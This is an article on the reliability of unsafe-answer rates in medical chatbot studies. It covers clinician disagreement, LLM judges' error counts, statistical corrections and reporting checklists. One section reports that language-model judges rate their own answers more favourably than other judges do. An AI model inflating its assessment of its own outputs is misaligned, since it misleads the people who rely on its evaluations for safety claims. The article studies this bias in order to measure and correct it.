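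Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions from the agreement figures, so physicians could skip the answers they felt least able to judge, while the best language model judges were scored on every answer. This probably makes the comparison slightly unfair to the language models.

### Two clinicians and four judges

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested judges on whether a chatbot responds appropriately when it lacks information it needs, a question closer to safety. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50. Answers counted as appropriate if they acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and as inappropriate if they were confident and definitive anyway. The same four models then judged all 200 answers.

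Some of these judgements are hard. One message broke off at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini noted that the question seemed incomplete, guessed the rest and answered no. GPT-5.5 rated the answer too confident, but Afrasyab concedes that a clinician might accept it.

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the answers without knowing the judges' verdicts or which model had written each answer. One independent clinician found 24 answers (48%) inappropriate and the other found 15 (30%). These two agreed on 37 of the 50 (kappa 0.47). The judges flagged between 16% and 34% of the same answers.

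The table counts each judge's false-safe and false-unsafe errors. A false-safe error is an answer that the judge passed and the clinician flagged, and a false-unsafe error is the reverse. "False" here means only that the judge disagreed with that clinician.

| Judge | Flagged, of 50 | Stricter clinician: false-safe, of 24 | Stricter clinician: false-unsafe, of 26 | More lenient clinician: false-safe, of 15 | More lenient clinician: false-unsafe, of 35 |
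|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| The other clinician | 15 or 24 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

Afrasyab concludes that the judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, and the counts support this for all four judges. The evidence that they were also more permissive than the more lenient clinician is weaker. Only GPT-5.5 flagged significantly fewer answers than that clinician did, and Grok flagged slightly more.

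Grok would pass the usual test for a judge, which is whether it agrees with clinicians as often as they agree with each other. It agreed with the two clinicians on 77% of answers on average, and they agreed with each other on 74%. But it missed nine of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician flagged as unsafe and five of the 15 that the more lenient one flagged. The test is easy to pass when clinicians disagree this often. No judge could have averaged more than 87%, because it would have had to contradict one of the clinicians on each of the 13 disputed answers.

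A judge can also flag about as many answers as a clinician without flagging the same ones. Gemini flagged 14 answers (28%) and the more lenient clinician flagged 15 (30%), but only seven answers were in both sets.

The judges passed some answers that both clinicians flagged as inappropriate, so the clinicians' disagreement does not explain all of the judges' misses. The published counts imply that there were 13 such answers. Grok passed between three and five of them, and each of the other judges passed between six and eight, or about half.

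Combining all four judges helped only under a strict rule. When a flag from any judge was enough to count an answer as inappropriate, the panel flagged 19 of the 50 answers (38%), a rate between the two clinicians' rates. It still passed eight answers that the stricter clinician flagged and five that the more lenient one flagged. When three of the four judges had to flag an answer, the panel missed 16 of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician flagged. Afrasyab treats the comparison of rules as exploratory because it tests eight rules on 50 answers.

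### How far to trust the Afrasyab results

Grok found 15 of the stricter clinician's 24 flags (63%). Because the sample had only 50 answers, from 33 different messages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 79%.

The way Afrasyab cut the messages may also have exaggerated the gap between judges and clinicians. Of the 33 messages, 24 stopped mid-word, 14 could still be answered, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help. The judges' average pass rate was 27 percentage points higher than the pass rate by majority vote of the three human raters on answers to messages that stopped mid-word. The gap was four points on the 12 answers to messages that ended at a natural break. A real patient is more likely to leave out a relevant fact than to stop typing mid-word, so the smaller gap may be more typical, but 12 answers are too few to be sure.

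Afrasyab discloses a conflict of interest as the study's sole author and one of its three raters. Afrasyab also audited the cut messages and founded Kinvectum AB, which paid for the study. Afrasyab's labels matched the stricter clinician's on 47 of 50 answers, so the majority label of the three raters usually matches that clinician's. The error counts in the table avoid this problem because they use only the two independent clinicians' labels.

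The clinicians may disagree because they favor different policies. Afrasyab suggests that one may want a chatbot to ask for missing information before it gives advice, while the other may accept conditional advice with a warning about what is missing.

### When a model judges its own answers

Afrasyab originally planned to use GPT-5.5 as the only judge. GPT-5.5 labeled 14% of its own answers inappropriate, which ranked it second, behind Opus (6%) and ahead of Grok (16%) and Gemini (28%). Its rate was 30% according to the other three judges. With all four judges included, it fell to third, behind Grok.

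The change of rank is minor because 14% and 16% differ by only one answer out of 50. The change in GPT-5.5's rate from 14% to 30% is much larger and could easily affect a published safety claim.

Part of that gap arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of every model's answers, not only its own. After allowing for this, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5's approval rate for its own answers was about 10 percentage points too high, but the confidence interval includes zero. Across all four models, judges tended to rate their own answers more favourably (p = 0.04), and this is the lowest p-value the test could give with four models and four judges.

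Philipp and colleagues found a similar pattern with more data. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while the fifth rated its own less favourably. The comparison does not adjust for how lenient each judge is in general, so some of the 8 to 16 point difference may have nothing to do with whose answers were being judged.

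A team can avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a different developer than the models it is testing. If it is comparing models from several developers, it should use the same panel of judges for every model and check whether the ranking changes when each judge is removed in turn. In Afrasyab's data, removing any one of the four judges did not change the ranking.

### What other validations measured

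Language model judges have matched or slightly exceeded clinicians' agreement in several other medical evaluations, but their tasks were quite different. For example, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of three language models to score the quality of medical texts.

| Study | What the judge decides | Judge with clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whether an answer contains a listed action | Weighted kappa 0.80 | 0.78 |
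| Bentley and colleagues | How safe a conversation is, on five dimensions | Alpha 0.81, with the consensus | 0.77 |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Macro F1 0.709 | About 0.68, estimated from the labels |
| Bedi and colleagues | How good a text is, from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.47, between averages | 0.43 |

In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues checked their grader against 1,410 labels from three physicians, and their two kappas are directly comparable. But physicians had already rated the harm of each action, so the grader only had to identify which actions an answer recommended. A kappa of 0.80 therefore shows that the grader did this well, but not that a language model can judge harm.

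Wu and colleagues also describe their grader as very strict. It often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, so this strictness could raise the published rate of severe harm even though overall agreement was high.

In the VERA-MH study by Bentley and colleagues, the main judge, GPT-4o, had an alpha of 0.81 with the consensus of three clinicians, while individual clinicians had an alpha of 0.77 with one another. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o and individual clinicians. GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350 pairs of grades, and clinicians disagreed with one another in 229 of 1,350, so GPT-4o agreed with clinicians almost exactly as often as they agreed with one another.

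The overall rates also matched closely. GPT-4o gave the "high potential for harm" grade to 21.8% of its items, and the clinicians gave it in 23.9% of their labels. But on "follows AI boundaries", GPT-4o gave that grade to only 3.3% of conversations, while the clinicians gave it in 13.7% of their labels. Most of this gap came from chatbots that diagnosed the user, which clinicians flagged in 27 of 270 labels and GPT-4o flagged in one of 90 conversations. GPT-4o graded more harshly than the clinicians on guiding users to human care, which offset much of this gap in the overall rate.

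Choosing a judge by its alpha could make this worse. Bentley and colleagues tried four models as judges and counted how many of the 106 high-harm grades in the clinicians' consensus each one found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but found the fewest (82, or 77%). GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and found the most (90, or 85%). The difference in alpha is too small to separate the two judges reliably, and a safety team would probably care more about the eight additional high-harm grades that GPT-5.2 found.

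If HealthBench's grader marks criteria as met about as often as physicians do, its macro F1 of 0.709 implies that physicians would agree with about 87% of its "met" labels but only 55% of its "not met" labels. They would therefore disagree with nearly half of the failures it reports. When one physician checks another's labels, the estimated rates are similar, at 85% and 51%, so the grader may be about as good as another physician.

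MedHELM gives the weakest support for replacing clinicians. Twenty clinicians scored subsets of 56 texts for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians per text, and the jury scored the same texts. The ICC of 0.47 measures agreement between the jury's average and the clinicians' average, while the 0.43 measures agreement between individual clinicians, so averaging gives the jury an advantage. The confidence interval for the 0.47 is also wide, from 0.10 to 0.69.

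BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference answer, reached 0.44 on the same texts. It also scored higher than the clinicians on this test, although it makes no medical judgement. The jury scored higher than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) and lower on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46).

Bedi and colleagues also rescaled each rater's scores to have the same mean and spread before calculating the ICC. This removes differences in leniency, which makes sense for ranking texts by quality. But a jury that scored every text a full point too high would get the same ICC as one that scored them correctly, and that kind of error can make a published unsafe rate wrong.

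### An unsafe rate with no clinicians at all

Some teams publish a rate of unsafe answers from language model judges without checking it against clinicians' labels. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score 2,849 answers to medical exam and research questions for seven kinds of harm, from factual error to loss of privacy. They took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and rated an answer "Critical" if any median reached 0.4 out of 1. On one set of exam questions, 13.4% of the answers were rated Critical.

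It is unclear what that percentage means, because the judges' prompt described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as acceptable, so an answer could count as Critical when the judges had reported only minor concerns. The strictest judge's average score was more than twice that of the most lenient judge, which was also the model that had written all the answers.

Taking the median limits the influence of any one judge, but it can't correct a mistake most of them share. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that physicians still need to check whether 13.4% of the answers are really unsafe, and that one of their own examples of a Critical answer may be a false alarm. Until they do, the judges' ratings can help choose which answers clinicians should read first, but the percentage is not an estimate of how many answers clinicians would call unsafe.

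### Counting a judge's errors against each clinician

A judge that agrees with clinicians as often as they agree with each other, on average, may still flag different answers as unsafe or report a different unsafe rate. Studies should therefore publish the judge's false-safe and false-unsafe counts against each clinician separately, as in the table of Afrasyab's results. Counts against the consensus are also useful, but they don't show which clinician's standard is closest to the judge's.

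The counts also let a team estimate what a clinician would have found in a larger set that only the judge has labelled. Let $f$ be the share of answers that the judge flags in the larger set. Let $s$ be the share of the clinician's flagged answers that the judge also flags, and $u$ the share of the clinician's passed answers that the judge flags. The clinician's rate would then be about

$$\frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

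Grok flagged 28% of the answers in Afrasyab's full set of 200. Against the stricter clinician, $s$ is 15/24 and $u$ is 2/26, which gives an estimate that 37% of the answers are unsafe. Against the more lenient clinician, $s$ is 10/15 and $u$ is 7/35, which gives 17%. Both estimates are rough because they rest on 50 answers, and they assume that Grok makes the same kinds of mistakes on the rest. More data would not remove the gap between the clinicians if they really apply different standards. Researchers can use a judge to extend a clinician's standard to thousands of answers, but they still have to choose which clinician's standard to use.

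According to *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models agreed with the study's main expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. The jury may be a good substitute for the main panels, but a team that trusts the second panel more would have less reason to use the jury.

A language model judge can also be stricter than clinicians, as in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), where a jury of language models tended to give lower scores than clinicians did. The jury's scores were within one point of the clinicians' in 79% of ratings for clinical safety, the lowest of any dimension, and in up to 93% for the others. A team has to check whether its own judge is too lenient or too strict with its own rubric, and check again whenever the developer updates the model.

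The judge's errors will not average out if it labels more answers. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of their judges five times on the same conversations, alpha between the runs was 0.92 or higher. A judge this consistent avoids most of the day-to-day variation that affects clinicians, but if it misses one kind of danger, it will probably miss it every time.

Clinicians should also read some of the answers that the judge passed, just as they should reread some that no clinician flagged. If a judge flags 100 of 2,000 answers and 2% of the other 1,900 are unsafe, the judge has missed 38 unsafe answers. A random sample of 200 passed answers would contain about four of these, enough to show that the judge misses unsafe answers but too few to estimate precisely how many.

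The validation set must also contain examples of the dangerous faults the judge is supposed to detect. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tested systems that write reports on rare diseases, every rating for invented facts fell into the same category, so the researchers could not calculate kappa or an ICC. If a set contains no examples of a dangerous fault, even perfect agreement can't show whether the judge would detect one. Teams can add answers with known faults, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, and report separately how many the judge flags.

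## Reading and reporting an unsafe rate

Readers of a safety study usually see only a percentage, often in a headline, and have to decide how far to trust it without seeing each rater's labels. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, reported that 5% to 13% of four popular chatbots' answers were unsafe. Their study is a good one to practise on because it is carefully designed and clearly described, yet only one physician judged each answer.

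Draelos and colleagues gathered 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" In late 2024 they put each question to the public versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama, producing 888 answers. They assigned each question to one of 15 physicians by specialty. That physician read all four answers in random order, without knowing which chatbot had written which, and called each one acceptable or problematic. The physician also tagged each problematic answer with what was wrong with it. The tag "unsafe" meant that something in the answer could harm a patient who acted on it.

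| Chatbot | Unsafe, of 222 | Problematic, of 222 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 (5.0%) | 48 (21.6%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17 (7.7%) | 61 (27.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 29 (13.1%) | 96 (43.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 30 (13.5%) | 70 (31.5%) |

The paper does not list the unsafe counts, but its percentages and test statistics imply them.

The unsafe tag probably misses some dangerous answers. The rubric had a separate tag for missing information, and one of its examples is an answer many clinicians would call unsafe: advice about a child's fever that doesn't mention that a feverish baby under three months needs emergency care. Physicians could put several tags on one answer, so some omissions may have received both tags. They gave the missing-information tag to between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers, with no significant difference between chatbots. If "unsafe" had included all such omissions,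 the unsafe rates would have been higher and the gap between the chatbots might have been smaller.

### From 5% to "millions of patients"

Draelos and colleagues conclude that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice. They start from an estimate that 43 million people in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. If each person asks one question and 5% of the answers are unsafe, chatbots give more than two million unsafe answers a month.

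The team chose the 222 questions partly for their risk, but this calculation treats them as typical of what people ask. The team left out questions people ask only for knowledge, such as whether adults can catch hand, foot and mouth disease from a child, because a patient is less likely to be harmed by acting on the answer. About a third of the questions it kept were about children, including 37 about newborns and infants. The rate for all medical questions could well be lower. It could also be higher, because the team's questions had none of the spelling mistakes and misleading details that real patients introduce.

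The figure also needs a baseline. Draelos and colleagues suggest that physicians who know the patient probably give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they had no physicians' answers to test this, and their raters might have flagged some of those too. In the diabetes study described earlier, clinicians flagged answers from a model and from other clinicians about equally often. Mixing physicians' answers in with the chatbots' would have shown how often the same raters flagged physicians' answers.

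### What one label per answer leaves unknown

The study cannot measure disagreement because no answer has more than one label. The 11 Claude answers labeled unsafe might be ones that any physician would flag, or ones that most would consider safe.

Comparing the physicians' flag rates would not show whether some were stricter than others, because they judged different questions. A paediatrician who flagged more answers than an internist might be stricter, or might have had more questions about babies. Several chatbots recommended giving water to infants, which can kill them.

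Draelos and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and explain that they preferred more questions to more labels per question. That is a defensible way to estimate an average, but a second physician could also have labeled 50 of the questions, which would have added 23% to the work and tested about 20 of the flags.

### How wide the interval should be

The 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate is 2.8% to 8.7% for Claude and 9.6% to 18.6% for GPT-4o. These intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest formula when a rate is low. They treat the 222 labels for each chatbot as independent.

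The labels are not fully independent, because each physician supplied about 15 of them. If one of the 15 physicians is unusually strict, that strictness affects a whole batch of answers at once. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of labels per physician and $\rho$ is the share of the variance in the labels that comes from differences between physicians. The standard error, which determines the width of the interval, grows by the square root of the design effect. With 222 questions and 15 physicians, $m$ is 14.8. If $\rho$ is 0.05, then

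$$\sqrt{1 + 13.8 \times 0.05} = \sqrt{1.69} = 1.30$$

so the standard error grows by 30%, and the 222 labels carry about as much information as 131 independent ones.

Nobody can calculate $\rho$ for strictness from this study, so 0.05 is an assumption. Two other sets of labels suggest a plausible range. In HealthBench, steady differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and the physicians in Forster and colleagues' study differed enough to put $\rho$ at about 0.10.

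| Assumed $\rho$ | Standard error multiplied by | Claude (5.0%) | GPT-4o (13.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.8% to 8.7% | 9.6% to 18.6% |
| 0.024 | 1.15 | 2.6% to 9.4% | 9.1% to 19.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.30 | 2.4% to 10.1% | 8.7% to 20.4% |
| 0.10 | 1.54 | 2.1% to 11.4% | 8.0% to 21.9% |

With $\rho$ at 0.05, the estimate of two million unsafe answers a month has an interval from one million to more than four million. This wider interval accounts for the possibility that another 15 physicians of the same kind would have been stricter or more lenient, but not for a different rubric, different kinds of question or a mistake that most physicians share.

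The design effect grows with the number of labels per physician. If three physicians had each judged 74 of the questions, the standard error would have more than doubled at the same $\rho$. To judge the precision of the unsafe rate, readers need to know how many raters shared the 222 questions as well as the number of questions.

### When most flags are false

Clustering makes a rate less precise. Mislabelling can also push it in one direction, and the effect is large when unsafe answers are rare.

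Suppose 3% of a chatbot's answers are truly unsafe, and raters flag 80% of the unsafe answers (their sensitivity) and pass 95% of the safe ones (their specificity). In a study of 2,000 answers, 60 are unsafe and the raters flag 48 of them. They also flag 97 of the 1,940 safe answers. The study reports 145 unsafe answers, or about 7%, which is more than twice the true rate. About two-thirds of the flags are false, even though the raters label about 95% of all answers correctly.

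Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed a correction in 1978 for the same problem in medical screening:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0725 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.03$$

It is the formula that converted an LLM judge's rate into a clinician's, with the truth in the clinician's place.

Draelos and colleagues did not measure their physicians' sensitivity or specificity. The next table shows what the corrected rates would be at several levels of specificity, assuming a sensitivity of 80%.

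| Assumed specificity | Claude | GPT-4o | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2% | 16.9% | 10.7 |
| 99% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 10.8 |
| 97% | 2.5% | 13.7% | 11.1 |
| 95% | 0% | 11.4% | 11.4 |

At a specificity of 95%, the physicians would have flagged about 11 of Claude's 222 answers even if all were safe, and they did flag 11. Claude's answers were not necessarily all safe, since some of the flagged ones may contain plain errors that anyone would confirm. But specificity was not measured, and changing it by a few percentage points moves Claude's estimated unsafe rate from 6% to zero. The same change barely affects the gap between the two chatbots, provided the physicians make mistakes equally often on both chatbots' answers.

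A team could estimate specificity by slipping in answers it knows are safe, but it would need many of them. If raters wrongly flagged five out of 100, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. In the example with a reported rate of 7%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 6.5%.

The correction also assumes that every answer has a true label. This is reasonable when the fault is a tenfold dosing error, but much less so when clinicians differ only in how much risk they accept, as they may over the warfarin reply. A team could treat an expert panel's majority verdict as the truth, but a rater's "specificity" would then partly measure how often that rater agrees with the majority.

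Researchers can avoid the assumption, without deciding which rater was right, by reporting how many answers were flagged by no raters, some raters and all raters. In Afrasyab's study, the two independent clinicians both called 13 of the 50 answers inappropriate (26%), split on another 13 (26%) and both passed 24 (48%). In Dinç and colleagues' study, all three reviewers flagged the same two answers out of 120 and split on none. The unsafe rate therefore depends on whose standard readers accept in the first study, but hardly does in the second. These shares depend on the number of raters, as the combining rules did, so researchers have to report that number beside them.

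### A level, a ranking or a change

People use unsafe rates to support claims that a certain share of a model's answers is unsafe, that one model is safer than another, or that a model has become safer over time. Disagreement among clinicians affects each kind of claim differently.

A claim about the unsafe rate itself depends most on who does the rating, because when stricter raters flag more answers, the rate rises by the same amount. "About 5% of Claude's answers are unsafe" means that the particular physicians who read the answers flagged about 5% of them.

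The ranking is more reliable in the study by Draelos and colleagues because the same physician judged all four answers to each question. A strict physician would tend to flag more answers from every chatbot, which raises all four rates but has less effect on the gaps between them. If the team had instead split the 15 physicians into four groups and given each group one chatbot's answers, differences in strictness alone could have produced a gap of nine or ten points between two equally safe chatbots, assuming $\rho$ is 0.05. The actual gap between Claude and GPT-4o was 8.6 points.

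The 95% confidence interval for that gap is 3.2 to 13.9 points. If the standard error were 30% larger, the interval would be 1.6 to 15.5, which still excludes zero. This wider interval probably overstates the uncertainty, because differences in physicians' strictness largely cancel out of the comparison. They don't cancel entirely, because a physician may object to one chatbot's habits in particular. For example, a physician who is especially concerned about giving water to infants will penalise whichever chatbots recommend it.

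The evidence supports only part of the ranking. After correcting for the six possible comparisons, Draelos and colleagues found that Claude had significantly fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o (p = 0.011) and Llama (p = 0.017). The other four differences were not significant. GPT-4o, which they call the least safe of the four, had just one more unsafe answer than Llama. The order also depends on the label, since Llama had far more answers labeled problematic than GPT-4o did.

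Smaller studies often cannot rank models. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* found unsafe rates of 5% to 15% among five chatbots answering questions about nerve pain caused by diabetes. That range is slightly wider than the one Draelos and colleagues found, but with only 60 questions it amounts to three unsafe answers versus nine, and the study detected no difference between the chatbots. According to the bacterial vaginosis study, which used 61 questions, its results also do not establish stable rankings or show that the chatbots are equally safe.

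Even a large, well-matched study ranks models only under its own rules. The order can reverse when researchers change the rule for combining labels, and it can shift when a model judges its own answers.

Claims about change over time are easy to get wrong because researchers usually recruit new raters for each study. Suppose a developer has 15 physicians judge a model this year and 15 others judge its successor next year. If $\rho$ is 0.05 and the true unsafe rate stays at 5%, the two panels could report rates about 3.5 points apart just because one is stricter. With three physicians on each panel, the rates could differ by nearly eight points. These figures already assume unlimited questions, so a larger test set would not reduce them.

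This problem is easy to address because old answers can be reused. Researchers can mix a sample of the earlier model's answers with the new ones and have the same clinicians judge both, without seeing dates or model names. Draelos and colleagues promised to release all 888 answers with the physicians' ratings and comments, so another team could include some of them in a study of current chatbots. If the new panel flags the old answers more often than the original physicians did, at least part of any apparent change comes from the raters.

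The model also has to stay the same throughout each round. Meta replaced Llama 3.0 with Llama 3.1 on its website while Draelos and colleagues were collecting answers, so 15 of the 222 Llama answers come from the older version. That is too few to matter much, but a slower study could average results from two quite different models.

### Why rates from different studies don't line up

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) covers an audit in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested five chatbots in February 2025. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic. Physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues used the same word for 31% of the answers they read, which were from late 2024. Both studies included Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that chatbots had become much worse within a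 few months.

The studies used different questions and different labels. Tiller and colleagues chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, stem cells and cancer, and worded their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Their experts graded answers on a scale, rating 30% of all answers only "somewhat" problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Draelos and colleagues used ordinary search questions and a yes-or-no label that also covered poor writing and failure to ask the patient for details.

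The headline of CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* leaves out how the questions were chosen and the grades the answers received, although the article explains that the questions were a stress test. "Half the time" is a fair summary of how the chatbots did on that test, but not an estimate of how often people get poor answers to their own medical questions.

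Readers can seldom adjust one study's unsafe rate to match another's rubric. In the bacterial vaginosis study, an answer is unsafe if it could plausibly contribute to missed warning signs. The physicians in Draelos and colleagues' study might have given the same answer only the missing-information tag. Someone would have to reread the answers to convert one rate into the other.

Researchers who want to compare their unsafe rate with an earlier study's could have their raters label a set of that study's answers using the new rubric. The difference between the old and new labels would show how much of the gap between the two studies' rates comes from the rubric and the raters together.

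### What a paper should report

Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, present CHART, a checklist for reporting such studies. They developed it through two survey rounds with 531 participants, including clinicians, methodologists, journal editors and patients, and three expert panel meetings. The checklist has 12 items and 39 subitems. Several concern the raters, but none specifically covers how much they agreed.

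The table lists what readers need in order to interpret an unsafe rate and whether CHART asks for it.

| What to report | Does CHART ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Model version and the dates of the answers | Yes |
| Where the questions came from, and their full wording | Yes |
| The definition of "unsafe", the cut-off, and whether omissions count | Partly: it asks for the standard used to judge answers |
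| How many raters took part, and their backgrounds | Yes |
| Whether raters knew which model wrote each answer | Yes |
| How raters trained | Only as part of the evaluation process |
| How many raters judged each answer, and how many answers each rater judged | Not specifically |
| The combining rule, and what happened to unresolved splits | Not specifically |
| Each rater's own unsafe rate | No |
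| The share of answers flagged by no rater, by some and by all | No |
| Positive agreement and one chance-corrected measure for the safety label, with intervals | No |
| A confidence interval for the unsafe rate that allows for clustering by rater | Only as part of the statistical methods |
| How the team decided on the sample size | Yes |
| Every answer, with every rater's label | Answers yes; for the labels, only where to find the study data |

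The study by Draelos and colleagues does well on CHART's items about raters, blinding and harmful answers, but it doesn't report how much the raters agreed. A paper can therefore follow much of the checklist without showing readers how much its unsafe rate depends on who judged the answers. Huo and colleagues plan to keep revising CHART, so they could fix this by adding one item on rater agreement.

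Some recent papers already report some of the items on the list well. The study of diabetic nerve pain gives each of its five raters' profession, qualifications and years of experience, from a chief physician with 27 years to a resident with three. It also reports that the raters practised telling incomplete answers from unsafe ones, the distinction that is hardest to interpret in the rubric used by Draelos and colleagues.

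*Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* reports a yes-or-no safety label, decided by a majority of five raters, as its prespecified main outcome. The same raters later graded how severe the harm could be for every answer the majority had called unsafe. They did not grade severity for answers that only one or two raters had flagged, so readers can't tell whether the outvoted raters had seen something serious.

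Studies should report agreement on safety separately because it can be lower than agreement on other qualities. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, Fleiss' kappa for safety was between 0.44 and 0.50, lower than for the other qualities that clinicians rated.

The agreement figure also needs a confidence interval. In the study of vascular and surgical patients' questions, raters disagreed on only two answers, and the kappa was 0.49 with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.00. The data were therefore compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to perfect agreement. Without the interval, a reader might have taken 0.49 as evidence of moderate agreement.

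A paper that reports scores should give the reliability of a single rater as well as that of the panel's average. Yu and colleagues do this, and for ratings of accuracy they report 0.65 for a single rater and 0.90 for the panel's average.

### How often studies report agreement

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people judged models' medical output, in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*. Only five studies (4%) used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters, while 17 used a t-test to compare averages. Others may have used a different measure of agreement, so the share that reported any is probably higher than 4%. Tam and colleagues found no statement in 80 of the studies about whether the raters knew who or what had written the answers.

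In a newer review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) covered 71 studies published up to July 2025. They use "reliability" mainly to mean whether people can trust a model's answers, not whether raters agree with one another. They recorded what each study measured, who the raters were and what scales they used, but their article does not give the number of studies that reported agreement.

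Yang and colleagues' data do show how many studies had little chance of measuring it well. Of the 71 studies, 22 had only one or two raters, only 12 assessed whether answers could cause harm, and five did not define the qualities raters were scoring. The most commonly reported limitation was the subjectivity of human judgement. They also cite the study by Draelos and colleagues, by then published in *npj Digital Medicine*, as evidence that models can give unsafe medical advice.

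Many teams already collect the labels needed to measure agreement. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review of models that process children's medical records, found 33 studies that compared a model with human labels, and 26 of them used more than one labeller. The labelling in those studies was a different task from judging a chatbot's advice, and not all of the labellers were clinicians. But wherever two people have labelled the same items, calculating their agreement takes a few minutes and no further clinical work.
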